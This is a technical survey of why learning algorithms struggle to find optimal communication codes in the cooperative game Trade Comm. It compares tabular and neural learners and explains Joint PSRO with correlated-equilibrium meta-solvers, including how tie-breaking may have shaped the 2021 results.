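### How the starting point decides the outcome

A *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points from which a learning method reaches a given equilibrium. In the hikers' game, where meeting at the summit is worth 2 and meeting at the car is worth 1, Alice prefers the summit if she thinks Bob will go there with probability above 1/3. The hikers will meet at the summit if both start above that threshold and at the car if both start below it. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a similar case with payoffs of 3 and 1. The threshold there is 1/4, so agents who start with a belief of 0.49 that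 the other will play the better action play it themselves from the first round.

A proof that a method converges near an equilibrium doesn't establish the size of the equilibrium's basin, the set of starting policies from which learning reaches it. In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) measured basin size in a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by pursuing a stag together but each can safely catch a hare alone. They started the agents from a 21 by 21 grid of initial policies. Ordinary policy gradient led to cooperation from 27.0% of these starting points. When the agents also took account of how their actions would affect the partner's learning, the share rose to 42.6%. The equilibria were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the learning rule.

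The outcome of learning can depend on the number of equilibria as well as their payoffs. In experiments by Sahitaj and colleagues, gradient ascent reliably reached an equilibrium when a game had only one equilibrium in which all types send the same signal. When a game had several such equilibria, the result depended on where gradient ascent started.

Basins of attraction explain failure well in the climbing game and the stag hunt, because the risky action is worthwhile only if the partner chooses it often enough. Trade Comm has no such threshold once the words are clear, because according to the formula with s and t, any listening by one player gives the other a reason to listen. But near a silent convention, this incentive is so weak that learning may take very long to respond to it. A random start also favors none of the possible codes, so which words begin to acquire meanings depends on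 chance and may differ between the two players.

### Would more exploration be enough?

If agents stop because they have not tried the right combination, making them explore more may still lead them to a poor equilibrium. Claus and Boutilier's convergence theorem applies to one-shot common-payoff games played repeatedly. If the agents keep trying every action but gradually experiment less often, they will almost certainly end up playing an equilibrium. The theorem does not guarantee a good equilibrium, and agents in the climbing game settled on a poor one.

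The amount of exploration affects whether agents find the best outcome. Matignon and colleagues trained independent Q-learners for 3,000 rounds on a game in which two matching pairs of actions give a reward of 10, mixing up those pairs gives a penalty of 100, and a safe pair gives a reward of 2. The agents chose almost randomly at first and less so as training went on. When randomness fell fastest, they never found a best outcome. Slower schedules raised the success rate to 61.7%, 84% and 96.6%, but with the slowest it fell to 73.4%, possibly because the agents were still choosing quite randomly at the end of training. In the climbing game, even a carefully tuned schedule succeeded in only 16% of trials.

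Exploration has theoretical support. In log-linear learning, one agent at a time reconsiders its action, usually picking one with a high payoff given the others' actions but sometimes making a mistake. Garrido-Merchán explains that as mistakes become rarer, this process spends nearly all its time at the maximum of the game's potential, a function that tracks how each agent's payoff changes when it alone switches. In a common-payoff game, the shared payoff is a potential function, so in the long run the process favours a best joint policy.

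The long-run result offers little help in Trade Comm. It requires agents to take turns and to judge each alternative by its true average payoff, which independent learners don't know. The best joint policies are also vastly outnumbered. The process visits each joint policy in proportion to e^(β × payoff), where a larger β means fewer mistakes. If agents choose among complete policies in the three-item game, β must exceed about 46 before the process visits the 1,296 best joint policies more often than the roughly 8 × 10^22 others combined. At that β, agents rarely make mistakes that reduce the payoff, but almost all the policies they could try are still useless.

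Constant exploration also makes a good code look less valuable to the agents that have found it. In Garrido-Merchán's version of the stag hunt, the stag is worth 4 to each hunter and the hare 3, yet log-linear learning with very rare mistakes spends 99.995% of its time at the hare equilibrium. This is because a partner's mistake badly hurts a hunter who goes after the stag, but not one who goes after the hare. The stag hunt is not a common-payoff game, but mistakes similarly do more damage to a perfect code in Trade Comm than to a silent convention. The code depends on four decisions, two words and two requests, whereas the silent convention depends only on the two requests. With twelve items and no exploration, the perfect code earns 12 times as much as the silent convention. It earns 9.9 times as much if each decision is random 10% of the time, and only 3.5 times as much at 50%.

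Experiments on Trade Comm itself also count against the claim. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* reports tests of independent learners with many settings. Exploration rates started between 20% and 100% for neural-network agents, and between 10% and 50% for agents that stored their estimates in tables. Training lasted up to 100 million rounds, and none of the agents solved the game. The tests covered only random exploration by each agent on its own. With this kind of exploration, a new use of a word helps only if the partner happens to try the matching request in the same situation, and if this happens often enough for both to learn from it.

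## What standard learning algorithms scored

The main tests of standard learning algorithms on Trade Comm are in *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration*, by Sokota and colleagues, and in Sokota's thesis, which uses a larger version of the game. No standard learner in either work found an optimal joint policy. Their scores ranged from about the value of guessing to more than half of the maximum.

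### The tests on Trade Comm

The main experiment used twelve items and twelve words. Sokota and colleagues compared independent Q-learning, hysteretic Q-learning, an actor-critic method with a central critic, value decomposition and the simplified action decoder. All five kept their estimates in tables, which had done better than neural networks in preliminary tests. The researchers tuned the learning and exploration rates and lowered both steadily so that they would reach zero after 100 million rounds. Each method had 32 runs of 24 hours each.

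None of the 160 runs found an optimal policy, even though each was scored on the best joint policy it discovered at any point. A planning method tested alongside them usually found one. Independent Q-learning, hysteretic Q-learning and the action decoder scored far above 1/144, the value of guessing, while the central-critic method and value decomposition barely exceeded it. Each method failed in all 32 of its runs, which is compatible with a success rate of up to about 9%.

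Sokota's thesis used fifteen items and tested only independent Q-learning and the action decoder, again with 32 runs each. The runs played between 50 and 70 million rounds in 24 hours, and none solved the game. The thesis doesn't list the individual scores, but it plots them on an axis that starts at 0.5, far above the 1/15 that a silent convention earns.

Sokota and colleagues also tested neural networks on a game with ten items. They used DQN, a form of Q-learning that stores past steps and trains on them repeatedly, and A2C, an actor-critic method. They tried 320 settings for DQN and 90 for A2C, with three runs of five million steps for each setting.

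| Items | Learners | Experience per run | Best scores | Silent convention | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Tabular Q-learning, action decoder | 50–70 million rounds | Above 0.5 | 0.067 | 0.004 |
| 12 | Tabular Q-learning, hysteretic Q-learning, action decoder | Up to 100 million rounds | Far above guessing | 0.083 | 0.007 |
| 12 | Tabular central critic, value decomposition | Up to 100 million rounds | Barely above guessing | 0.083 | 0.007 |
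| 10 | DQN | 5 million steps | About 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | A2C | 5 million steps | At most 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

### What the agents had probably learned

The ten-item scores are close to the two baselines. This suggests that the best DQN pairs had learned to match their requests but hardly communicated, and that the A2C pairs had at most learned to offer the items they held.

The scores alone can't confirm this, because different policies can get the same score. A one-way code also scores 0.1. A pair scores exactly 0.12 if each player has one word for a single item and another word for the remaining nine, because 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 of the 100 deals then succeed. The gap between 0.10 and 0.12 could also be luck, since 0.12 is the best result from 960 runs. If the researchers measured each score over 1,000 rounds, a policy that averages 0.1 would score 0.12 or more about one time in 50.

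The tabular Q-learners on fifteen items had clearly got beyond a silent convention. A pair's payoff cannot exceed the number of words player 1 uses divided by the number of items, so a score above 0.5 means that player 1 used at least eight words and player 2 understood many of them. If each player picked a word at random for each item, never changed it, and learned to interpret the other's words perfectly, the pair would earn about 0.49 on average with fifteen items. The tabular learners were probably stuck at partial codes, in which some items share a word while other words go unused.

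The neural-network agents scored lower on ten items, but they also had far less practice, so the networks themselves may not be the cause. They trained for five million steps, at most a tenth of the experience that the tabular learners had on fifteen items. DQN's memory was also small, holding at most 10,000 steps, or about 5,000 rounds of one player's decisions, whereas random play on ten items produces a successful trade only once in 10,000 rounds.

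### Q-learning and its more forgiving variants

Independent Q-learning moves an estimate part of the way towards each new result:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (result − old estimate)

Hysteretic Q-learning, which Matignon and colleagues proposed in 2007, uses a smaller learning rate when a result is worse than expected, to keep an agent from giving up a good action because its partner was experimenting. Suppose player 1 rates a request at 0.5, and the trade fails because player 2 acted at random. With a learning rate of 0.1, ordinary Q-learning lowers the estimate to 0.5 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.5) = 0.45. A hysteretic learner with a rate of 0.01 for worse-than-expected results lowers it only to 0.495, and would need about ten failures to reach 0.45. A success would raise either learner's estimate from 0.5 to 0.55.

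This makes a hysteretic learner overrate risky actions. With these two rates, a request that succeeds with probability p gets an average rating of about 10p/(1 + 9p), so one that works one time in twelve gets 0.48 instead of 0.08. More reliable requests still rank higher, and one that always works gets 1, so the agent can recognise the best request once its partner's code is stable. Hysteretic updates can therefore protect a code from the partner's experiments, but they don't help the players choose the same code in the first place.

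A lenient learning agent ignores most bad results for an action it has rarely tried, and takes more of them into account as it gains experience. Sokota and colleagues did not test lenient learning. In Trade Comm it might help a pair hold on to its rare early successes, since both players would remember the same successful round. But it would also preserve conflicting successes, such as one round in which "red" worked for the apple and another in which it worked for the book.

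### Actor-critic with a central critic

An actor-critic agent has an actor, which stores a probability for each action, and a critic, which estimates the expected payoff. When an action's payoff exceeds the critic's estimate, the agent raises that action's probability. A central critic also takes the partner's item and action as input during training.

Sokota's thesis gives the update as the gradient of the log-probability of the player's action, multiplied by q(w, a) − v(w). Here w is the full state of the game, including both items, and a is the pair of actions. The payoff expected before the players act is v(w), and the payoff expected after they act is q(w, a). If the players hold an apple and a cup and usually fail to trade them, v might be 0.01. The difference, called the advantage, is then 0.99 for a success and −0.01 for a failure. The critic's estimates can depend on both items,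 but player 1 must still choose a word based only on its own item.

Sokota and colleagues suggest that this method did badly because its policies are stochastic, which works poorly in a game with rare rewards. For a trade through a code to succeed, two words and two requests must all be right. If each is right with probability 0.9, the trade succeeds only 66% of the time, and the probabilities are far lower at the start of training.

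Q-learners explore at random too, but otherwise they choose the action with the highest estimate. Even a tiny accidental difference between the estimates for two words makes player 1 send one of them nearly every time it holds the apple, which gives player 2 something to interpret. An actor that starts with equal probabilities keeps sending all twelve words until rewards change those probabilities. This may be why the Q-learners found partial codes, and it would also fit the low A2C scores. Sokota and colleagues did not test this explanation separately.

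### Value decomposition

Value decomposition assumes that the value of a joint action is the sum of one part per agent. The agents train the sum on the shared reward, and each then picks the action that maximizes its own part. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues introduced the method in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (2017). One of their games, Fetch, gives the team 3 points when an agent picks up an item and 5 when it returns one. Although the reward did not show which agent had earned it, the network learned separate parts that mostly matched each agent's own pick-ups and returns.

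A sum works well in Fetch because each agent earns points through its own actions. In Trade Comm, neither player earns anything unless their choices match. Suppose each player can use code A or code B, and they earn 1 if they use the same one and 0 otherwise. Write f for player 1's part of the sum and g for player 2's. The values assigned to the two matching pairs add up to

[f(A) + g(A)] + [f(B) + g(B)].

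The values of the two mismatched pairs add up to [f(A) + g(B)] + [f(B) + g(A)], the same total as for the two matched pairs. The true totals are 2 for the matched pairs and 0 for the mismatched pairs. If the players try all four pairs equally often, the best fit gives every pair a value of 0.5, and neither code looks better than the other.

Sokota and colleagues likewise suggest that the additive assumption caused the poor result. The sum can favour a code once the players use that code most of the time, but it offers little help at the start. The thesis also describes a later method by Rashid and colleagues, which replaces the sum with any function that increases with each agent's part. That function cannot represent the matching problem either, because whether A is better than B for one player depends on what the other does.

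### The simplified action decoder

When a player experiments with a word, its partner may mistake the experiment for part of the code. Hengyuan Hu and Jakob Foerster addressed this problem in *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019). During training, a player tells its partner both the action it took and its *greedy action*, the one it rates highest. If player 1 would normally send "red" for the apple but tries "green", player 2 receives "green" and a note that the usual word was "red". After training, the players stop experimenting, so the two actions are the same and the note is unnecessary.

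Sokota's thesis suggests that the note does harm in Trade Comm. A word affects the outcome only through the partner's response, so player 1 would try "green" mainly to find out how player 2 responds to it. If player 2 also learns from the note that the usual word was "red", it can respond to "red" and ignore "green".

Results from another game in the thesis fit this explanation. Abstracted Tiny Bridge is a cooperative version of bridge in which players use bids to tell their partners about their hands, but the bids also determine the contract. The action decoder did better than independent Q-learning on average in that game, but the thesis describes its performance on Trade Comm as especially poor. The two games also differ in other ways, so this is only weak support.

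### Results on the Tiny Hanabi Suite

The six games of the Tiny Hanabi Suite are small enough for a computer to find the best joint policy by checking every possible one. Sokota and colleagues tuned each of the five tabular methods over nine settings and averaged 32 runs.

The thesis counted a game as solved by a method only if all 30 runs had an optimal policy after one million rounds. It first picked the best of nine settings for each method, then reran most of the methods with that setting.

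| Method | Games solved, 2021 paper | Thesis, best setting | Thesis, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Hysteretic Q-learning | 4 | not tested | not tested |
| Actor-critic with a central critic | 1 | not tested | not tested |
| Value decomposition | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Simplified action decoder | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Action decoder with value decomposition | not tested | 3 | not repeated |

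When the thesis reran methods that had scored five games, each scored at least one game fewer. One variant of the action decoder, in which players name their greedy action only when they have experimented, fell from five games to three. The thesis attributes such drops to selection, because the score of the best of nine settings is partly luck. A difference of one game between two methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

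Value decomposition did well here despite failing on Trade Comm, but adding it to the action decoder made the results worse. Hu and Foerster's own agent for the full game of Hanabi combined the two.

Game C was the hardest for the learners in the table. None of those that the thesis tested solved it with any setting, although methods that choose both players' policies together solved all six games. Its payoffs, from the appendix of the 2021 paper, show why:

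| Cards (player 1, player 2) | After A | After B |
|---|---|---|
| I, i | a pays 3, b pays 0 | a pays 0, b pays 3 |
| I, ii | a pays 2, b pays 0 | both pay 3 |
| II, i | both pay 2 | a pays 3, b pays 0 |
| II, ii | a pays 0, b pays 1 | a pays 0, b pays 2 |

In game C, the best policy has player 1 play A with card I and B with card II, and earns 2.5 on average. But if player 2 responds at random, A earns only 1.25 with card I, while B earns 2.25. Player 1 therefore tends to learn B for card I. If it then uses A for card II, player 2 can still tell the cards apart, and the pair earns 2.25. This is an equilibrium, so to reach 2.5 the players would have to reverse the code together. Trade Comm doesn't favor one word over another in this way, so failures on the two games can have different causes.

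### Later tests

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the 2021 comparison with current learning methods, or even with the same five methods and more computing power. Later work that includes Trade Comm either tests other kinds of algorithm or uses much smaller versions of the game.

*Configurable Mirror Descent* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared several forms of mirror descent with counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) on Trade Comm with two items. Mirror descent shifts a policy towards better actions while keeping it close to earlier policies, and CFR is a method best known from poker. The paper classed Trade Comm as a general-sum game, so it measured success mainly by *NashConv*, the sum of what each player could gain by changing only their own policy. NashConv is zero at every Nash equilibrium, so a pair with a silent convention can get the same perfect score as a pair with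 a full code.

Players can reach a NashConv of zero, the best possible score, while still guessing. Methods of this kind typically start with every action equally likely. If they use exact averages, all words then have the same value, and an update that treats equal values equally will never favour one. The players can learn to offer what they hold, but they keep asking for items at random. They earn 1/4, and no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Only rounding errors or added randomness could break the tie.

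Li and colleagues also plotted social welfare, the sum of both players' payoffs. This measure does distinguish these outcomes, since it is 0.5 for guessing, 1 for a silent convention and 2 for a full code. They say their method's welfare was competitive with or better than that of the other methods, but they don't say whether any method solved Trade Comm.

Heymann and Lanctot avoided the tie by starting each of their 100 runs from a random policy. Their baseline, a *no-regret* learner, does about as well over time as the best fixed choice in hindsight. They tested it on a game with two items and two words, and on one with three of one and two of the other. In both games, it reached the best payoff less often than the same learner with their changes to training. Standard learning can therefore fail even in a game with 22 information states.

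They also built a game in which Alice sees whether a hidden state is "same" or "different" and chooses heads or tails. Bob sees her choice but not the state, and can choose heads, tails or pass. Passing is attractive while Alice's choice carries no information, so Bob learns to pass before she has learned to signal. A version of CFR failed in all 1,000 runs of 400 episodes each.

Researchers have tried newer policy-gradient methods on Hanabi, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change a policy. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) found that a basic policy-gradient method outperformed PPO over several runs on a simplified version of the game. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) trained ten independent PPO agents for 30 million steps each, on a version with three colours and three ranks, to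 see how well separately trained agents play together.

Neither experiment shows how PPO would do on Trade Comm. In Hanabi, a hint names a colour or a rank, so it is informative before the players have agreed on a code, and the team earns points for each card it plays correctly. In Trade Comm, the words start without meaning, and a partly correct trade earns nothing.

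## Training a population of policies against correlated equilibria

In the tests above, each agent learned against a single partner that was also changing. Population training instead keeps every policy found so far and trains each new one against a mixture of the old ones. Luke Marris and colleagues used this approach in *Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* and found optimal joint policies for Trade Comm with three items. Their success depended on how they chose the mixture, and probably also on how their software broke ties.

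### The PSRO loop

The starting point was policy-space response oracles (PSRO), an iterative method that Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017. An "oracle" in PSRO is any procedure that returns a best response, either by exact calculation or by reinforcement learning.

1. Give each player one starting policy, such as choosing every action at random.
2. Play each of player 1's policies against each of player 2's, and enter the average payoffs in a table, the *meta-game*.
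3. Apply a rule, the *meta-solver*, that assigns probabilities to the policies in the table.
4. For each player, find a best response to a partner that picks its policy with those probabilities, and add it to the player's pool.
5. Return to step 2, unless neither player's best response earns more than the current mixture does.

The search in step 4 covers every policy in the game, including those outside the table, so the pools can keep growing.

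Suppose both players in three-item Trade Comm start by playing at random. A best response to a random partner offers the item it holds but can only guess what the partner holds. If those guesses are random, the meta-game after one round of the loop looks like this.

| | Player 2 acts at random | Player 2 offers its own item |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 acts at random** | 1/81 | 1/27 |
| **Player 1 offers its own item** | 1/27 | 1/9 |

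The meta-solver now determines what the players train against next. *Fictitious Cross-Play* (Xu, Liang and colleagues, 2023) describes two older methods as PSRO with a particular meta-solver. The loop becomes fictitious play if the meta-solver gives every policy the same probability, and the double oracle method if it picks a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game. With equal probabilities, each player in the example would train against a partner that still acts at random half the time. A Nash equilibrium immediately rules out random play, because offering one's own item earns three times as much against either partner.

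PSRO works best in competitive games. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that responds only to its opponent's latest policy can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back. PSRO keeps all three policies and can find the equilibrium that plays each a third of the time. All Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value, so reaching any of them is enough. It is not enough in Trade Comm, where some equilibria have higher payoffs than others.

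Xu and colleagues also consider games between two teams. PSRO keeps its guarantee in these games if each team finds a joint best response, with all its members changing their policies together. This doesn't help with Trade Comm because the two players have no opponents, so finding a joint best response would mean finding an optimal joint policy, which is already the problem they are trying to solve.

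### One distribution for both players

The original PSRO gives each player its own probabilities over policies, and the players draw independently. Suppose each pool contains codes A and B from the three-item example, which disagree about every word. If each player tosses a coin to choose its code, they match half the time and earn 1/2 on average, whereas they always earn 1 if a single coin toss decides for both.

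*Joint PSRO*, Marris and colleagues' version, can represent the single coin because it assigns probabilities to pairs of policies. It chooses these probabilities so that they form an equilibrium. Suppose a trusted device draws a pair from this distribution and privately tells each player its own policy. The distribution is a *correlated equilibrium* (CE) if no player gains by departing from its recommendation after seeing it. It is a *coarse correlated equilibrium* (CCE) if no player gains by ignoring the device and committing to one policy before seeing the recommendation.

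Write σ(a, b) for the probability that the device recommends policy a to player 1 and policy b to player 2, and G(a, b) for the payoff of that pair. For player 1, a CE requires that for every recommended policy a and every alternative a′,

Σ_b σ(a, b) × [G(a′, b) − G(a, b)] ≤ 0,

where Σ_b means the sum over all of player 2's policies. A CCE requires only that for every alternative a′,

Σ_a Σ_b σ(a, b) × [G(a′, b) − G(a, b)] ≤ 0.

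The conditions for player 2 are the same with the roles reversed. Adding up the CE conditions for a given a′ over all recommendations gives the CCE condition, so every CE is also a CCE, but some CCEs are not CEs. Suppose the device recommends code A to both players 40% of the time and code B to both 40% of the time. In the remaining 20%, it recommends code A to player 2 and a useless policy to player 1, who is told to offer an item player 1 doesn't hold. The pair earns 0.8 on average. Player 1 would accept this arrangement in advance, because always using code A would earn only 0.6. But after receiving the useless recommendation, player 1 would do better by switching to code A. The distribution is therefore a CCE but not a CE.

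Joint PSRO comes in two versions, which differ in the best responses they add. The CCE version adds one per player in each round. For player 1 it is the policy a* that maximises

Σ_b σ(b) × G(a*, b), where σ(b) = Σ_a σ(a, b).

In other words, player 1 knows how often player 2 uses each policy but not which one it is using now. The CE version finds a separate best response for each policy a that the device might recommend, maximising

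Σ_b σ(b | a) × G(a*, b),

where σ(b | a) is the probability that player 2 has policy b when player 1's recommendation is a. In the example above, the CCE version responds to a partner that uses code A 60% of the time and code B 40% of the time. The CE version responds to a partner that certainly uses code A when player 1 hears "code A" or the useless recommendation, and certainly uses code B when it hears "code B".

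The CE version needs more computation than the CCE version. If every policy in a pool has positive probability and each one gets its own best response, the pool can double in each round. With two players and 50 policies each, the meta-solver also chooses 2,500 probabilities subject to 4,900 conditions for a CE, but only 100 conditions for a CCE.

### Choosing among the equilibria

A meta-game usually has many correlated equilibria, and the meta-solver has to pick one. The choice can matter a lot, for example in a game where each player chooses code A or B and the payoff is 1 if the codes match and 0 if they don't.

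Let x be the probability that player 1 uses A while player 2 uses B, and y the probability of the reverse. Under the CE conditions, neither x nor y can exceed either the probability that both players use A or the probability that both use B. The CCE conditions are the same when each player has only two policies, because committing to one policy changes what a player does only when the device would have recommended the other.

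The distributions that meet these conditions form a solid shape with five corners, and every correlated equilibrium is a mixture of those corners.

| Both use A | Both use B | Player 1 A, player 2 B | Player 1 B, player 2 A | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Marris and colleagues tested three families of meta-solver that choose from such a set.

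A *maximum-welfare* solver picks an equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Here, either matched pair or any mixture of the two qualifies, since all are worth 1. Since there may be many such equilibria, the version in the experiments chose one at random.

A *maximum Gini* solver spreads the probability as evenly as the equilibrium conditions allow by maximising the Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities. The uniform distribution has an impurity of 3/4, compared with 1/2 for an even mixture of the two matched pairs. Since the uniform distribution is an equilibrium of this game, the solver selects it, although its expected payoff is only 1/2. The maximum Gini solution is always unique, and standard methods for quadratic programs can compute it. A stricter variant first maximises the payoff that players lose by departing from the recommendations, then spreads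 the probability. In this game it selects the even mixture of matched pairs, which has an expected payoff of 1.

A *random vertex* solver draws a random weight for each pair of policies and finds the equilibrium with the highest weighted sum. This equilibrium is a corner of the set of equilibria, and in this game it could be worth anything from 1/2 to 1.

Correlation can raise the payoff when players have different interests. Two drivers at a junction each prefer to go while the other waits, and a traffic light can give them turns without a crash, which independent choices cannot. Correlation can't raise the best achievable payoff in a common-payoff game, because the value of a correlated equilibrium is a weighted average of the payoffs of individual joint policies and so can't exceed the best of them. Once training has found an optimal pair of policies for Trade Comm, the designer can use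 that pair without a correlation device, so correlation can only help with finding it.

### How a worse mixture can help the search

A version of Trade Comm with two items shows that training against a mixture that leaves room for improvement can lead to new policies. It can therefore make sense to train against a mixture worth 1/2 even when one worth 1 is available.

Suppose each player's pool contains two silent conventions. Under the first, a player always asks for the kind of item it already holds, and under the second, it always asks for the other kind. Two players earn 1/2 if they follow the same convention and 0 otherwise, so the meta-game is the game of codes A and B with all payoffs halved. Suppose also that player 1 happens to send "red" whenever it follows the first convention and "green" whenever it follows the second.

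The maximum Gini solver makes all four pairs equally likely, which gives an average payoff of 1/4. Player 2 can raise this to 1/2 by listening. If it asks for its own kind after "red" and for the other kind after "green", it always follows player 1's convention. This policy is new, so the loop adds it to the pool. A maximum-welfare solver would use only the matched pairs. These already earn 1/2, and no best response to partners who ignore words can earn more, so the loop would stop.

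This is still far from a code, because player 2 can infer from the word which convention player 1 follows, but not which item player 1 holds. The pair also earns no more than it would with one silent convention. But player 2 now has a reason to react to words, which it would not have if its partner followed a single convention.

### The test with three items

Marris and colleagues ran both versions of Joint PSRO on Trade Comm with three items and three words. All policies started random. The researchers calculated best responses and payoffs exactly by going through the whole game tree, so that differences in the results would come from the meta-solvers. In each round, they added one best response per player, which in the CE version was the one with the largest gain. They stopped any unfinished run after six hours. They ran each meta-solver five times if it involved chance and once if it was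 deterministic.

The main measure was the sum of both players' payoffs, which is 2 for an optimal joint policy.

| Meta-solver | What the players train against | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact CE and CCE solvers | A maximum-welfare, maximum Gini or random vertex equilibrium | All reached the optimum |
| Approximate maximum Gini CCE | A spread-out distribution that is almost an equilibrium | Missed the optimum |
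| α-Rank | Pairs favoured by a simulated process of switching policies | Did well |
| Random joint | One pair picked at random | Slow progress |
| Uniform | All policies equally often | No progress |
| Projected replicator dynamics | Policies that have grown more common through above-average payoffs | No progress |

The approximate solver tolerated small gains from departing, up to 1% of the level at which the uniform distribution over all pairs of policies would have qualified as an equilibrium. Even this small tolerance may affect the search. An exact solver leaves no gain from switching to a policy already in the pool, so any best response that offers a gain must be new. With an approximate solver, the best response may be an old policy that still offers a small gain, and adding it again gives the players nothing new to learn from.

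Uniform probabilities and projected replicator dynamics both treat the players' choices as independent. Both also give some weight to poor policies, and projected replicator dynamics does so because it sets a minimum share for every policy. A correlated equilibrium gives no weight to a policy that another policy in the table always beats, such as random play in the table with entries from 1/81 to 1/9.

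The result for α-Rank surprised the researchers and conflicts with a remark in the paper's main text that traditional meta-solvers are inadequate for this cooperative game. The common payoff may explain the result. α-Rank simulates players who switch policies one at a time, mostly towards higher payoffs, and measures how often each pair of policies comes up in the long run. When both players share a payoff, a switch that improves it for one improves it for both, so the payoff tends to rise until neither player can gain by switching to another policy in the table. If players almost never make a switch that lowers their payoff, the process spends nearly all its time at Nash equilibria of the meta-game. Any mixture of Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium, so on Trade Comm α-Rank may act much like a CE solver.

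The test is good evidence that the choice of meta-solver matters, since every run had the same start and found best responses the same way. It is weaker evidence that correlation itself helps. In a common-payoff game, the pair of policies with the highest payoff in the table is a Nash equilibrium of the meta-game, so a maximum-welfare solver can put all its weight on that pair and still find an optimal policy.

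A game with three items is also very small. Each round consists of two items, two words and two requests, which gives I^8 possible rounds with I items and I words. That is 6,561 rounds for three items, 100 million for ten and about 430 million for twelve. Finding an exact best response by going through all of them soon takes a lot of computation, and the loop requires many best responses.

### What the convergence theorem promises

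Marris and colleagues proved that the CE version of Joint PSRO reaches a CE of the full game if its meta-solver always picks an exact CE of the meta-game, and that the same holds for the CCE version with CCEs.

The proof relies on a finite game having finitely many deterministic policies. The meta-solver's distribution is an equilibrium of the meta-game, so no player can gain by switching to a policy already in its pool. Any gain found in the best-response step must therefore come from a new policy, so the process must eventually stop. When it does, no policy in the full game offers a gain, so the distribution is an equilibrium of the full game too.

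The theorem does not guarantee a good equilibrium. In three-item Trade Comm, a pair with a silent convention earns only 1/3 but meets every condition for stopping. The running time can also be exponential in the worst case. Player 1 has about ten billion policies with three items, so proving that the search must end before it runs out of policies gives little indication of how long it will take. In the experiments, the search was much faster than the worst case.

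The loop can also get stuck if it updates only some of the players in each round. Marris and colleagues give an example in which player 1 receives a best response in even rounds and player 2 in odd rounds. The meta-game has two equilibria. Only player 1 can improve on the first, and only player 2 can improve on the second. If the meta-solver picks the first in odd rounds and the second in even rounds, no policy is ever added to the pools, although neither is an equilibrium of the full game. The proof rules this out by requiring the meta-solver to keep its choice until a new policy is added. Choosing at random should also avoid the problem, as long as the choice doesn't depend on whose turn it is.

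A maximum-welfare solver can stall because it keeps returning to the best pairs of policies found so far. If those pairs form an equilibrium of the full game, the players learn nothing new. The researchers therefore consider it essential to choose at random among equilibria with the same highest welfare. Different choices expose each player to different partners, and the player may find an improvement with one partner that isn't available with the others.

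Randomising does not always solve this. In *Sheriff*, a bargaining game between a smuggler and an inspector who can take bribes, the randomised maximum-welfare solver in the CCE version settled on a suboptimal equilibrium. The stricter maximum Gini solver also did not find the best equilibrium in the rounds it was run. The approximate solver that failed on Trade Comm was accurate enough for Sheriff, so the ranking of meta-solvers depends on the game.

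The starting policies can also determine which equilibria training can reach, and the best one may not be among them. Training is guaranteed to reach some equilibrium whichever policies it starts from.

### The role of tie-breaking

Later research casts doubt on how much the meta-solver contributed to the success on Trade Comm. *Neural Population Learning beyond Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Marris and colleagues, 2024) compared the exact version of Joint PSRO with one that learns its best responses using neural networks. The comparison covered six games, including Trade Comm with three items, with five runs each. Both versions approached a CCE in every game, but neither reached the highest-paying equilibrium in Trade Comm.

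The exact method had done so in 2021. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to how ties were broken. When several actions were equally good, the standard best-response program in OpenSpiel always chose the first on its list. This gave both players the same arbitrary preferences, which could help them coordinate without learning to. The 2024 experiments used a program that splits its choices evenly among tied actions.

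An even split can stop learning immediately if players start at random, because it leaves them at the guessing equilibrium, which is worth 1/9 with three items. Liu and colleagues also found that learning made no progress from random play in Trade Comm, so they used a different starting policy for that game but not for the other five.

Tie-breaking can't fully explain the 2021 results, because uniform probabilities and projected replicator dynamics used the same best-response program and made no progress. A shared preference among tied actions seems to have helped, but only when combined with a suitable meta-solver.

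The two sets of experiments also differed in their choice of solver. For numerical stability, Liu and colleagues used an approximate maximum Gini solver throughout, with a tolerance of 0.01. The solver that failed on Trade Comm in 2021 was of this kind. Liu and colleagues report no run that separates the solver's effect from that of the tie-breaking rule.

### Learned best responses

The neural version, NeuPL-JPSRO, stores all policies in one network and gives each a vector that selects it. To add a best response, the researchers train a new policy with partners supplied by a frozen copy of the network. The new policy can reuse what the network has learned about interpreting observations. As the main network learns to imitate the new policy, a penalty discourages changes to the old ones.

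This saves a lot of work when policies have skills in common. Ordinary PSRO may have to train every best response from scratch, which Xu and colleagues give as one reason researchers use it less than self-play in complex games. The convergence proof needed a small extension because the learned policies are partly random. If a best response always mixes tied policies in the same way, the number of possible mixtures is still finite, so the loop must end.

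The network may have had a further disadvantage on Trade Comm, because it represents the partner's behaviour by at most the 96 most likely pairs of policies in the current equilibrium. This loses almost nothing in most of the six games, but in Trade Comm an average of 234 pairs had a probability above 0.001, more than in any other game. Each omitted pair is unlikely, so it isn't clear how much this mattered. The exact version has no such limit and still missed the best equilibrium.

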